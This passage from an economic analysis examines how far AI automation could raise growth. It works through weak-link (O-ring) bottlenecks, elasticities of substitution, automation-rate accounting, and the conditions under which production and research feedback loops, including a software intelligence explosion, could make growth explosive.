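Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, people spend a smaller share of their income on a task as it becomes much cheaper, so further savings are worth less and the simple product overstates large gains. In the worked example, the product is 3.2 percent, while the exact answer is 2.9 percent. In the extreme scenario, the product is 14.4 percent, while the full model gives 13.4 percent, even with a small gain from research added. If tasks could easily replace one another, spending would shift towards the cheap ones and the product would be too low. This error doesn't affect the results of Korinek and colleagues, who solve their equations exactly, and it is negligible for a gain as small as Acemoglu's estimate.

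A more serious weakness is that the forecaster has to assume how capable AI will be. The estimate will be too low if AI improves faster than assumed and too high if progress stalls. Acemoglu's inputs in effect describe the AI of 2023, so rapid progress since then has made his estimate too low. The scenarios have a milder form of the same weakness, because better AI doesn't speed up AI development within the model, and any such effect has to be included in the assumed path.

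Treating automation as a one-off saving also makes the estimate too low. Jones and Tonetti find that replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first if firms switch as soon as the costs are equal. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the industries studied. If machines took over 12 percent of human work and then improved 3 points a year faster than people, TFP growth would be about 0.2 percentage points a year higher (0.6 × 0.12 × 0.03) for as long as the difference lasted. Korinek and colleagues include this later gain for tasks that AI takes over, but not for work that machines already did before 2024.

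The formula leaves out new goods because it multiplies savings by current spending, which is zero for products that don't exist yet. A forecaster who applied it to the internet in 1990 would have counted cheaper letters and catalogues but not search engines. Omitting new goods makes the estimate too low by an unknown amount. Korinek and colleagues do include new tasks for workers, but these only give people work and add no new kinds of output.

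The treatment of research has the same effect. In the scenarios, AI helps research only by making the economy richer, which increases research budgets. If GDP is 5 percent higher, research spending rises by 5 percent, and yearly TFP growth rises from 1.00 percent to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. The authors regard this as a lower bound because it leaves out the feedback that produces explosive growth in other models. The economist Jonathan Haskel instead treats AI as an aid to innovation and estimates that it will add as much as one percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*. That is close to what Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points of TFP growth would imply for labour productivity after firms have invested, so including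 innovation doesn't necessarily produce a very large estimate.

The model leaves out robotics, so AI can never affect more than the 62 percent of work in cognitive jobs. Capable robots would raise output above the model's figures, but they would probably push wages below its figures for workers outside those jobs, such as electricians and cleaners, who gain in the model because machines cannot replace them. The omission is minor for 2030 but serious for 2050, and it is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop where they do.

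Some omissions make the estimates too high. Aghion and Bunel point out that a few large companies dominate the supply of data and computing power. These companies could keep prices above costs and shut out new firms, which would slow the spread of AI and violate the theorem's assumption of an efficient economy. The model also leaves out recessions. As Axios notes, people who lose their jobs to AI may spend less, which could lead to layoffs elsewhere. The extra demand from building data centres, which the model also omits, has the opposite effect.

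### What 5 percent growth would require

The model can also be used to calculate how much work AI must take over to produce a given growth rate. Without AI, output per person in the model grows 1.67 percent a year, so for growth to reach about 5 percent, AI has to add about 3.3 percentage points a year for five years. The table shows how much work AI must take over in those five years, starting from almost none, if everyone who loses a job finds another.

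| How AI is assumed to work | Share of human work AI takes over in five years |
|---|---|
| As in the modest scenario: 26% saving, half of it automation | 38% |
| As in the substantial scenario: 36% saving, three-quarters automation | 22% |
| As in the extreme scenario: 55% saving, nine-tenths automation | 14% |

Even 14 percent would be ten times the mid-2026 figure of 1.4 percent. The substantial scenario reaches 12 percent by 2030. Its growth per person averages only about 3.3 percent a year over the five years to 2030, but rises to about 5 percent a year by the end of that period. The model stops there, so it doesn't show whether growth would keep rising.

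If the substantial scenario's curves continued to 2035, AI would be doing about 46 percent of the work that people did before, and output per person would grow by roughly 8 percent a year between 2030 and 2035. That would be a high-impact outcome even without any of the extreme scenario's assumptions. With scarcer capital, growth would still be about 6 percent a year. If the modest scenario's curves continued to 2050, growth would never average much more than 3 percent a year over any five-year period.

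Acemoglu's estimate and the modest scenario both imply a moderate-impact outcome. To reach the same conclusion, a forecaster who expects something like the substantial scenario needs a reason to think its growth will fade soon after 2030. It plausibly could, because the remaining cognitive tasks may be much harder to automate than the first 12 percent, and firms may be slow to reorganise around AI. Investment could also fall short, since continuing the curves to 2035 would take about 70 percent more capital than the country would otherwise have.

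## Checking how far unautomated tasks limit growth

If the substantial scenario continued to 2035, output per person would grow by about 8 percent a year. Many economists doubt that growth could get that high, mainly because people would still have to do some essential work. Michael Kremer, the economist behind the population model, gave this idea its best-known form in 1993. As Conversable Economist recounts, he named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Better engines would not have made up for the failed seal. How much such weak links slow the economy depends mostly on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

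### What happens when some tasks become free

Economists usually describe weak links with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task *i*, αᵢ is the weight of that task (the weights add up to 1) and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

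Y = 1 / (Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ)

Doing more of one task shrinks only that task's term in the sum. Even an infinite amount of that task leaves the other terms unchanged, so total output stays finite.

Suppose the output of every task starts at 1, so total output is also 1. AI then makes a share *s* of the tasks free, and their terms vanish. If the workers stay in those tasks, where they no longer add anything, total output rises to 1/(1 − *s*). If they all move to the other tasks, each remaining task has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers as before, and total output rises to 1/(1 − *s*)². Both results ignore capital.

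| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output if workers stay (σ = 0.5) | Output if workers move (σ = 0.5) | Output if workers move (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 720 times |

The first row roughly corresponds to software, which makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. Unlimited free software would therefore make the country only a few percent richer.

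Output grows slowly at first and much faster once few tasks are left. Suppose σ is 0.5, another 1 percent of the original tasks becomes free every year, and workers always move to the tasks that are left. In the first year, output rises by 2 percent. When half the tasks are left, the same step raises output by 4 percent, and when a tenth are left, by 23 percent. Going from 2 percent of the tasks left to 1 percent quadruples output.

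Growth stays steady if machines instead take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* human tasks each year. Taking over 2 percent of them raises output by about 4 percent, whether people still do most tasks or very few. As in Clancy's model of research, growth speeds up only if this fraction, the automation rate, rises.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that live music kept getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in 1800, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen sharply. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is the weak-links effect as it appears in spending.

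Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines become nine times as productive at half of all tasks, while everything else stays the same. Output rises by 80 percent, but the share of spending on those tasks falls from 50 to 10 percent. Another ninefold improvement then raises output by only 10 percent.

Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously. The falling share is good evidence that σ is below one, but it does little to show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

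### How much the elasticity matters

Most estimates are of the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts it at 0.3, and two recent papers that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating new tasks. They use 0.3 in their own model.

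The choice of σ matters a great deal. They consider a case where AI does half of all human work with infinite productivity. That half earns about a third of GDP. GDP would rise by less than a fifth if σ were 0.3, rise by half if it were 0.5, and more than triple if it were 0.75.

However, this calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle and that no new machines are added. The same formula gives much larger gains if either assumption changes.

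| What happens after AI takes over half of human work (σ = 0.3) | Rise in GDP |
|---|---|
| Displaced workers produce nothing else | 19% |
| They move to the remaining human tasks | 48% |
| They move, and capital grows in step with output | 169% |

Spread over the 24 years to the end of 2050, the last gain would add about 4.2 percentage points to annual growth, enough for a high-impact outcome. The middle one would add only 1.7 points. Both require enormous numbers of office workers to become carers, builders and electricians, and many would not. Still, a low elasticity alone does not rule out severe change. With σ at 0.3, a tenfold improvement in AI's productivity gives almost the whole gain that infinite productivity would.

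### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti wanted to measure how fast machines have replaced people, but no statistical office collects a history of automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. In these estimates, the automated share across private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

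They combined this with official data in a few steps:

1. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew 2.3 percent a year.
2. When machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks, workers can concentrate on the rest, which adds 1/(1 − σ), or 1.43 percentage points. At 1.7 percent a year, automation therefore contributed about 2.4 points.
3. That leaves −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and for everything else.
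4. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year. Since capital earned 35 percent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to make up the difference.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, TFP growth since then would have been 87 percent lower.

The weakest part is the use of ChatGPT to estimate automation rates, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge in their January 2026 draft. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point advantage of machines shrinks to 0.1. In the January draft, the advantage was at least 5 points in every sector, but by March the minimum had fallen to about 3. The task lists also include only work that already existed in 1950. The broad conclusion that growth came from applying machines to more and more tasks seems sound, but the exact rates deserve little trust.

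The same accounting gives a rough test for a high-impact outcome. If labour's share of income is stable, annual percentage growth in output per person is about 1.43 times the automation rate, minus 0.1. Growth of 5 percent therefore requires machines to take over about 3.6 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, a little more than twice the historical rate. Between 1987 and 2017, the rate was 3.2 percent in the software industry and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. If labour's share fell from 60 to 50 percent over the five years, the required rate would be about 4.7 percent, because when that share is falling, output grows more slowly than step 1's measure.

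### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation speeds itself up. A richer economy spends more on research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In their baseline, machines across the economy keep improving at the historical pace. In the fast case, they all improve as quickly as machines in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones calls this case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

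Baseline growth stays close to its past rate. In the January draft, output was 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been with constant growth, and 19 percent higher by 2060. The March draft cut the 2060 gain to 13 percent. Even for that smaller gain, 2060 is probably too early, because growth in the March draft reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and such a slow rise could not produce a 13 percent gain before about 2075.

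In the fast case of the March draft, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In slides that Jones presented in May, it reaches 13 percent by 2040. If machines eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite before 2060. These dates are already out of reach, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth above 4 percent, whereas actual growth was about 2 percent in 2025. If this acceleration began in 2027 instead, everything would happen seven years later. On the March figures, growth would then approach 10 percent around 2047 and pass the 5 percent mark well before that.

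| | Baseline | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth 20 years after the start | just over 2% | nearly 10% |
| High-impact outcome by 2050 | No | Yes, if the break begins by the early 2040s |

A forecaster looking at 2050 can mostly ignore whether people will always have to do a few tasks and concentrate on the automation rate. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, and machines did the rest with infinite productivity, output would be 3.6 times as high, but growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year. In the baseline, however, the path with some permanently human tasks looks the same for 75 years as the path to full automation.

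Jones and Tonetti published a newer version of the paper in November 2026. The figures changed a lot earlier that year and may have changed again, but the difference between the two cases is far larger than any of these revisions.

In his essay on AI and the economic future, Jones considers both extremes possible but expects the truth to lie between them. He writes that growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but speed up its harms, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. According to the author's note in a Chinese translation of the essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. Anthropic approached him after the essay was in proofs.

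### Replies from people who expect faster automation

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) considers the January draft a reasonable account of the past but doubts it will persuade anyone who expects rapid growth. Little in the model is specific to AI, and an economist could have written its basic equations ten years ago. He suggests five changes.

The first concerns where inventors direct their effort. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors have a strong incentive to work on whatever has become the bottleneck. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, supports this point. It describes an economy in which machines improve at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation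 keeps advancing. However, childcare and home repairs have been expensive for decades, and the incentive to automate them has not yet produced machines that can do them.

Coey would also add digital workers, whose number grows with investment instead of with the birth rate. The model can already represent them as a sudden jump in the productivity of machines at many tasks, because its machines can do any task once they are productive enough. The disagreement is therefore again about the automation rate.

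His third suggestion is to let workers and machines perform a task together. In the model, a machine either replaces the worker at a task or doesn't help at all. If a nurse with an AI assistant could look after twice as many patients, the weak link would get stronger even though no machine could do the nurse's job. The early experiments on customer service and writing found gains of this kind, so this may be his strongest objection for the next ten years.

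The model also treats AI research like any other research, so it leaves out AI that helps to build better AI. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), other theorists find that fast enough automation can produce explosive growth despite bottlenecks. Coey also doubts that parameters from the past 40 years will still hold, because AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. He admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

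Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast case. He attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person, which he expects around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show the effects of AI whose learning carries over from one task to another.

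Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will beat people at any of these tasks that growth requires. He gives little evidence for such an early date. He extends METR's trend from software to physical work, although robots in late 2026 could not reliably do such jobs in unfamiliar places. He makes a much stronger case that if such robots did arrive by 2030, the historical automation rate would be a very poor guide to the following decade.

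### An elasticity from a world that needed people

Every estimate of the elasticity comes from an economy in which all industries needed people. When wages rose, a firm could buy a better machine, but not one that could do everything its workers did. McCluskey argues that the elasticity therefore stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

He is only partly right, because σ describes how well tasks substitute for each other, whoever does them. A house needs wiring whether a person or a robot installs it, and no amount of plumbing makes up for missing wires. But AI could change how fast the supply of a scarce task grows. The model's human workforce grows by 1 percent a year, while factories might double the number of robots every few years. If those robots did the scarce tasks, growth could be very fast even with an elasticity of 0.3. The elasticity would then apply to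 whatever became scarce next, which McCluskey expects to be something like energy.

The elasticity may also be higher over decades than over the shorter periods that most studies cover. People and firms eventually reorganise around cheaper options, as listeners did when recordings replaced most live music. A forecaster should therefore give some weight to values of 0.5 or more, even if 0.3 is the best estimate from existing data.

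### Which tasks growth depends on

In the production function above, the economy cannot grow without limit unless the output of every task does. Pascual Restrepo, an economist who studies automation, drops this assumption. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), he calls a task bottleneck work if the economy can grow without limit only when the amount of the task, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. Producing energy is a plausible example. Other work is supplementary. People may enjoy it and pay for it, but the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. Professional sport might be an example.

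*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains that in Restrepo's model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People may go on doing supplementary work, but growth no longer depends on them. Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work makes McCluskey's argument more precise. A list of tasks that robots cannot do is evidence against explosive growth only if the economy cannot expand without those tasks. Kindergarten teachers, for example, matter much less to growth once the economy no longer needs human workers.

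Physical tasks are the most likely to remain bottlenecks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard to automate. Walking, vision and the use of hands evolved over millions of years, but evolution had very little time to shape our ability to do chess or algebra. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds the assumption that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power is limited, people may keep doing those tasks just because automating them takes too much of it. If computing power grows without limit, people keep doing them only if automating at least one of them would take an infinite amount.

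There is no known reason that automating physical work with robots would be infinitely expensive, so physical work is more likely to delay fast growth than to prevent it forever. But the delay could easily last beyond 2040, since the chance of cheap and reliable robots by then is only about 35 percent. Without them, AI that took over office work could still make the country up to 2.7 times as rich, by the calculation above with σ at 0.3. Growth would then slow until machines could do the remaining work.

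### Weak links inside a job

Checking AI's work may be a bottleneck even in office work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that growth depends less on the cost of automation than on the cost of having people check the results. If checking takes half as long as doing the task, AI can at most double what a worker produces, however fast and cheap it is. If checking takes a tenth of the time, the limit is a tenfold increase. The limit disappears only if people trust AI to check its own work or accept its mistakes.

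Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that the gains from automation also depend on whether the steps AI can do come one after another. If AI can do the first five of ten steps, a person has to take over only once. If it can do every other step, the work changes hands nine times, and each time someone may have to explain or check it. They find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

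Weak links can also protect workers. When AI takes over part of a job, the remaining tasks often become more valuable, and Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* that workers' income can rise as a result. They conclude that measures that add up the automatable tasks in a job will exaggerate how many workers AI displaces. This protection makes the employment mark harder to reach, but it ends when AI can do the last essential task in the job.

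### Signs that weak links are giving way

GDP would be a late sign of automation. In the example where 1 percent of tasks becomes free each year, half of all tasks become free before growth doubles. Forecasters can learn more from the tasks, prices and incomes in the theory.

| What to watch | If weak links still hold | If they are giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Close to 1.7% | Above 3.6% for several years |
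| Computers' share of income | Falls as computing gets cheaper | Rises for many years as computing gets cheaper |
| Prices of care, repairs and building work | Rise faster than other prices | Rise more slowly than other prices, while people buy more of these services |
| Robots | Work mainly in factories and warehouses | Rewire old houses or care for frail patients for less than a person's wage |
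| Time people spend checking AI's work | Grows about as fast as the work | Grows much more slowly than the work, with no rise in costly mistakes |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Computers' share of income also rose during the dot-com boom and then fell back, so a few years of heavy spending on data centres would prove little. A surge in electricians' pay would show that AI is making the rest of the economy richer, but also that wiring is still a weak link. Prices are more informative when combined with quantities. If home care became cheaper only because families had lost income, they would buy less of it. Capable robots would lower the price and increase the amount of care.

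## Checking whether feedback loops could make growth explosive

Weak links limit growth only while people still have to do some of the essential work. If machines can do nearly all of it, growth can speed itself up in two ways. In the production loop, machines replace workers, so a country can use its output to build more machines, which then produce more output. In the research loop, AI speeds up research, including research on AI, and the resulting technology speeds up research further. World population once grew through a similar loop, which ended when richer families began to have fewer children. The production loop depends mostly on how cheap capable robots become, and the research loop depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

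### Output that buys more workers

Machines that need people to run them bring diminishing returns. In the textbook model with a capital exponent of 0.4, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 32 percent. Investment then grows more slowly than the stock of machines, and growth fades unless technology improves.

Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, also covers the opposite case, in which a machine can do anything a worker can. Output is then

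Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what one of each produces in a year. Twice as many machines now produce twice as much. If the country invests a share *s* of its output, and a share *d* of its machines wears out each year, growth approaches

*s*A − *d*

Suppose that each year a machine produces output worth half its cost, the country invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of machines wear out. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 5 percent a year, even without new ideas. If a machine produces output worth its full cost each year, growth is 15 percent. If A, the yearly output per dollar of machines, keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

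Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages may rise or fall. They rise quickly if people remain even slightly different from robots, because abundant machines make human work more valuable. They can fall if owners buy robots instead of investing in equipment that helps workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap an AI worker has to be. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of building an AI that does one person's work is at most

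$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

With 20 percent of output invested, the limit is about $15,000. The formula also implies growth rates for other costs. It leaves out wear and tear, so the last column shows the results if a tenth of all machines wears out each year.

| Cost of an AI worker | Yearly growth without wear | Yearly growth with 10% wear |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 65% | 55% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
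| $50,000 | 13% | 3% |
| $150,000 | 6% | none |

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate of the cost is $15,000, the 2023 price of enough computing hardware to match the human brain, which they take to perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The estimate assumes that AI software uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and it leaves out the cost of a robot body. A body costing another $35,000 would cut growth from 30 to 13 percent, before accounting for wear. The production loop is therefore a strong argument for severe change only if robots become cheap and durable.

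The loop can start before machines are able to do every task. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines can do a share *b* of tasks and people can do all of them. People remain the scarce input as long as

K/*b* > L/(1 − *b*)

that is, as long as there are more machines for each task they can do than people for each task left. Measure machines by how many workers each can replace, and suppose there are nine machines for every worker. The two sides are equal when machines can do 90 percent of tasks. Beyond that point firms no longer have enough machines for all the tasks machines can do, so an extra machine is as useful as an extra worker. As Trammell and Korinek explain, Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed in 2024 that an economy reaches this point if automation outpaces the growth in the number of machines. If automation stays ahead, growth can take off while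 some tasks still need people.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so the research loop has to overcome diminishing returns. Let *b* now be the percentage increase in research effort needed to improve technology by 1 percent. If AI does all the research in a field, and its own improvement is the only source of extra effort, progress speeds up when *b* is below one and slows down when it is above one.

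Estimates of *b* vary greatly between fields. Those in the table come from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), and the survey by Trammell and Korinek.

| Field | *b* | Technology after research effort doubles |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 3.1 | 1.25 times as good |
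| US economy, corrected for researchers' ability | 1.7 | 1.5 times |
| Computer chess | 1.2 | 1.8 times |
| Image recognition | 0.7 | 2.6 times |
| Language models | 0.5 | 3.7 times |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 32 times |

The second row corrects for the fall in researchers' average ability as a larger share of the population went into research. AI companies can avoid this problem by running many copies of their best model.

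Even with *b* at 3.1, a sudden increase in research effort would cause a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and the capacity has been doubling every ten months. If total research effort rose tenfold, TFP growth would at first jump from about 1 percent a year to 10 percent, then fade as ideas got harder to find. After five years, TFP would be about 31 percent higher than otherwise. If the extra researchers often duplicated each other's work, so that ten times the effort brought only about three times the progress, the gain would be about 10 percent.

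The larger gain would be enough for a high-impact outcome, although growth would never explode. That gain requires AI to replace whole research teams, including the people who run the laboratory, and requires firms to use the new ideas at once.

### Adding up the loops

Most improvements in AI help more than one kind of research, so looking at each field separately understates the feedback. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when the combined loops make growth accelerate without limit. In their model, the size of the AI workforce depends on the number of computers, the quality of the chips and the quality of the software. Suppose this workforce grows by 1 percent. The effects come back to it in four ways:

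1. AI does a share *f*ₛ of the tasks in software research, so research effort there rises by *f*ₛ percent and software improves by *f*ₛ/*b*ₛ percent.
2. In the same way, chips improve by *f*ʜ/*b*ʜ percent, where *f*ʜ is AI's share of hardware research.
3. AI does a share *f*ʏ of the tasks in producing goods and services. Once investment has caught up, output and the number of computers both rise by *f*ʏ percent.
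4. AI does a share *f*ᴀ of all other research, which raises TFP by *f*ᴀ/*b*ᴀ percent. Higher TFP leads to more investment, so output and the number of computers rise by *f*ᴀ/((1 − *a*)*b*ᴀ) percent, where *a* is capital's share of income and 1 − *a* is labour's.

If these four effects add up to more than 1 percent, the AI workforce gains more than the original increase and growth accelerates. The condition for explosive growth is therefore

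*f*ʏ + *f*ₛ/*b*ₛ + *f*ʜ/*b*ʜ + *f*ᴀ/((1 − *a*)*b*ᴀ) > 1

This example uses *b*ₛ = 1, *b*ʜ = 0.2, *b*ᴀ = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6. If AI does the same share *f* of tasks everywhere, the left side is *f* × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or 7.54*f*. Growth becomes explosive once AI does 1/7.54, or 13 percent, of tasks. The other thresholds are calculated the same way.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Threshold with *b*ʜ = 0.2 | Threshold with *b*ʜ = 1 |
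|---|---|---|
| Production and all research | 13% | 28% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 50% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% | 100% |

The low thresholds depend heavily on the figure for chips, which supplies 5 of the 7.54. That figure comes from the period of Moore's Law, when chips doubled in efficiency about every 18 months while the number of researchers grew a fifth as fast. But expensive equipment and advances in other industries also contributed to those gains. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill attribute about 60 percent of the inputs to human thinking, which raises *b*ʜ from 0.2 to about 0.33 and the first threshold from 13 to 18 percent. They also expect returns to fall as the current kind of chip approaches its physical limits. If *b*ʜ reached 1, the first threshold would be 28 percent.

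Full automation of production alone makes the left side of the formula exactly 1, which gives the steady growth of the capital-only model. Any automated research on top of that makes growth accelerate. But if AI did all research outside software and hardware, but nothing else, the left side would be only 0.54.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. Output becomes infinite within six years. The sum is 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33, a third above the threshold of 1. If *b*ₛ were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be just under 1 and growth would not explode. The six years start only when AI does all software research, which it did not do in late 2026.

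A more basic problem is that the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so unlimited progress on even a small share of tasks eventually makes total output unlimited. The best estimates are below one. At those values, automating a fixed share of tasks, whether 13 percent or 28, is not enough to make growth explosive, and machines have to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is still possible with such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Automation that fast is plausible, but it is a much harder condition to meet than a fixed threshold.

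### Why a related model finds almost no gain by 2030

By this formula, the Anthropic Institute's scenarios should come close to explosive growth. If AI did 12 percent of the work in every field, its overall share in the substantial scenario for 2030, the sum would be 0.9. At 30 percent, the share in the extreme scenario, it would be 2.3. Yet Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, so the difference presumably comes from the papers' assumptions rather than a disagreement between researchers.

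The most important difference is that the scenarios fix AI's progress in advance, which removes the two largest terms from the formula. Without them the sum is only 0.18 in the substantial scenario and 0.46 in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues also assume that physical tasks hold research back, and they use an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks.

The formula shows whether growth will accelerate but not how soon. Extra research adds only a little to the stock of ideas each year, so its effect takes a long time to become large. If research effort doubled overnight in mid-2026, TFP growth would rise from 1 to 2 percent a year, and by the start of 2030 productivity would be only about 3.5 percent higher than without the doubling. A forecaster whose scenario already includes AI's own progress can reasonably ignore the research loop for 2030, but not for 2050.

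### Whether software could improve on its own

The fastest version of the research loop would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of computers and human researchers. Whether this can happen depends on *b*ₛ, and small differences in its value have large effects. The table assumes that AI does all the research without duplicating effort, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

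| *b*ₛ | Change in the time each doubling takes | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter than the last | 1.7 years |
| 0.83 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 1 | No change | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 19% longer | 12 years |

Tadepalli doubts that efficiency alone is enough, because no number of first-year students can match one outstanding researcher. He therefore requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow the research as a whole. It also has to get more work out of each computer, because a fixed number of computers would otherwise be spread over more and more tasks.

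He measures the first kind of progress with METR's time horizons. In his calibration, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the research work that still needed people, so this condition holds comfortably. The second condition holds by a much smaller margin. The computing needed for a given result has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates is 1.07, barely above the 1 that an explosion needs.

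When Tadepalli varies all the inputs within the range of published estimates, 49 percent of the simulations end in an explosion. Because the ranges only reflect how much existing estimates disagree, he warns that this figure isn't a probability. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for that rate end in an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

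The evidence for returns in software is weak because laboratories have bought far more computing power for experiments as well as hiring more researchers, yet Tadepalli's ratio is calculated as if staff produced all the progress. If human thinking contributed 60 percent, as in the estimate for chips, and computing power had grown as fast as staff, the ratio would be 0.64. But if efficiency tripled each year, as other researchers have estimated, the original ratio would rise to about 1.3. The true figure could therefore be above or below one.

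Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also think the odds are about even. Their rough estimates assume that AI has already automated the work and that nobody slows it down on purpose.

| What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Chip technology alone | 65% |
| Chip production alone | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

The chances rise when AI improves more of the chain, because the effects add up as in the formula above. But producing more chips requires robots that can build factories, so the highest figures apply to a later stage. The figures also measure only whether progress would accelerate, not how far it would go.

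### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers still need to test their ideas, and large experiments take many chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two models to estimate how easily research labour can replace this computing power, and got opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could keep progress accelerating. In the other model, which accounts for experiments near the size of the largest current systems, they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about zero.

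Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important. If the elasticity of substitution between them is zero, an unlimited number of AI researchers would add nothing to progress. With an elasticity of 0.5 they would double it, and with an elasticity of one or more there would be no limit to how much they could increase it. The computing bottleneck could therefore prevent a software explosion.

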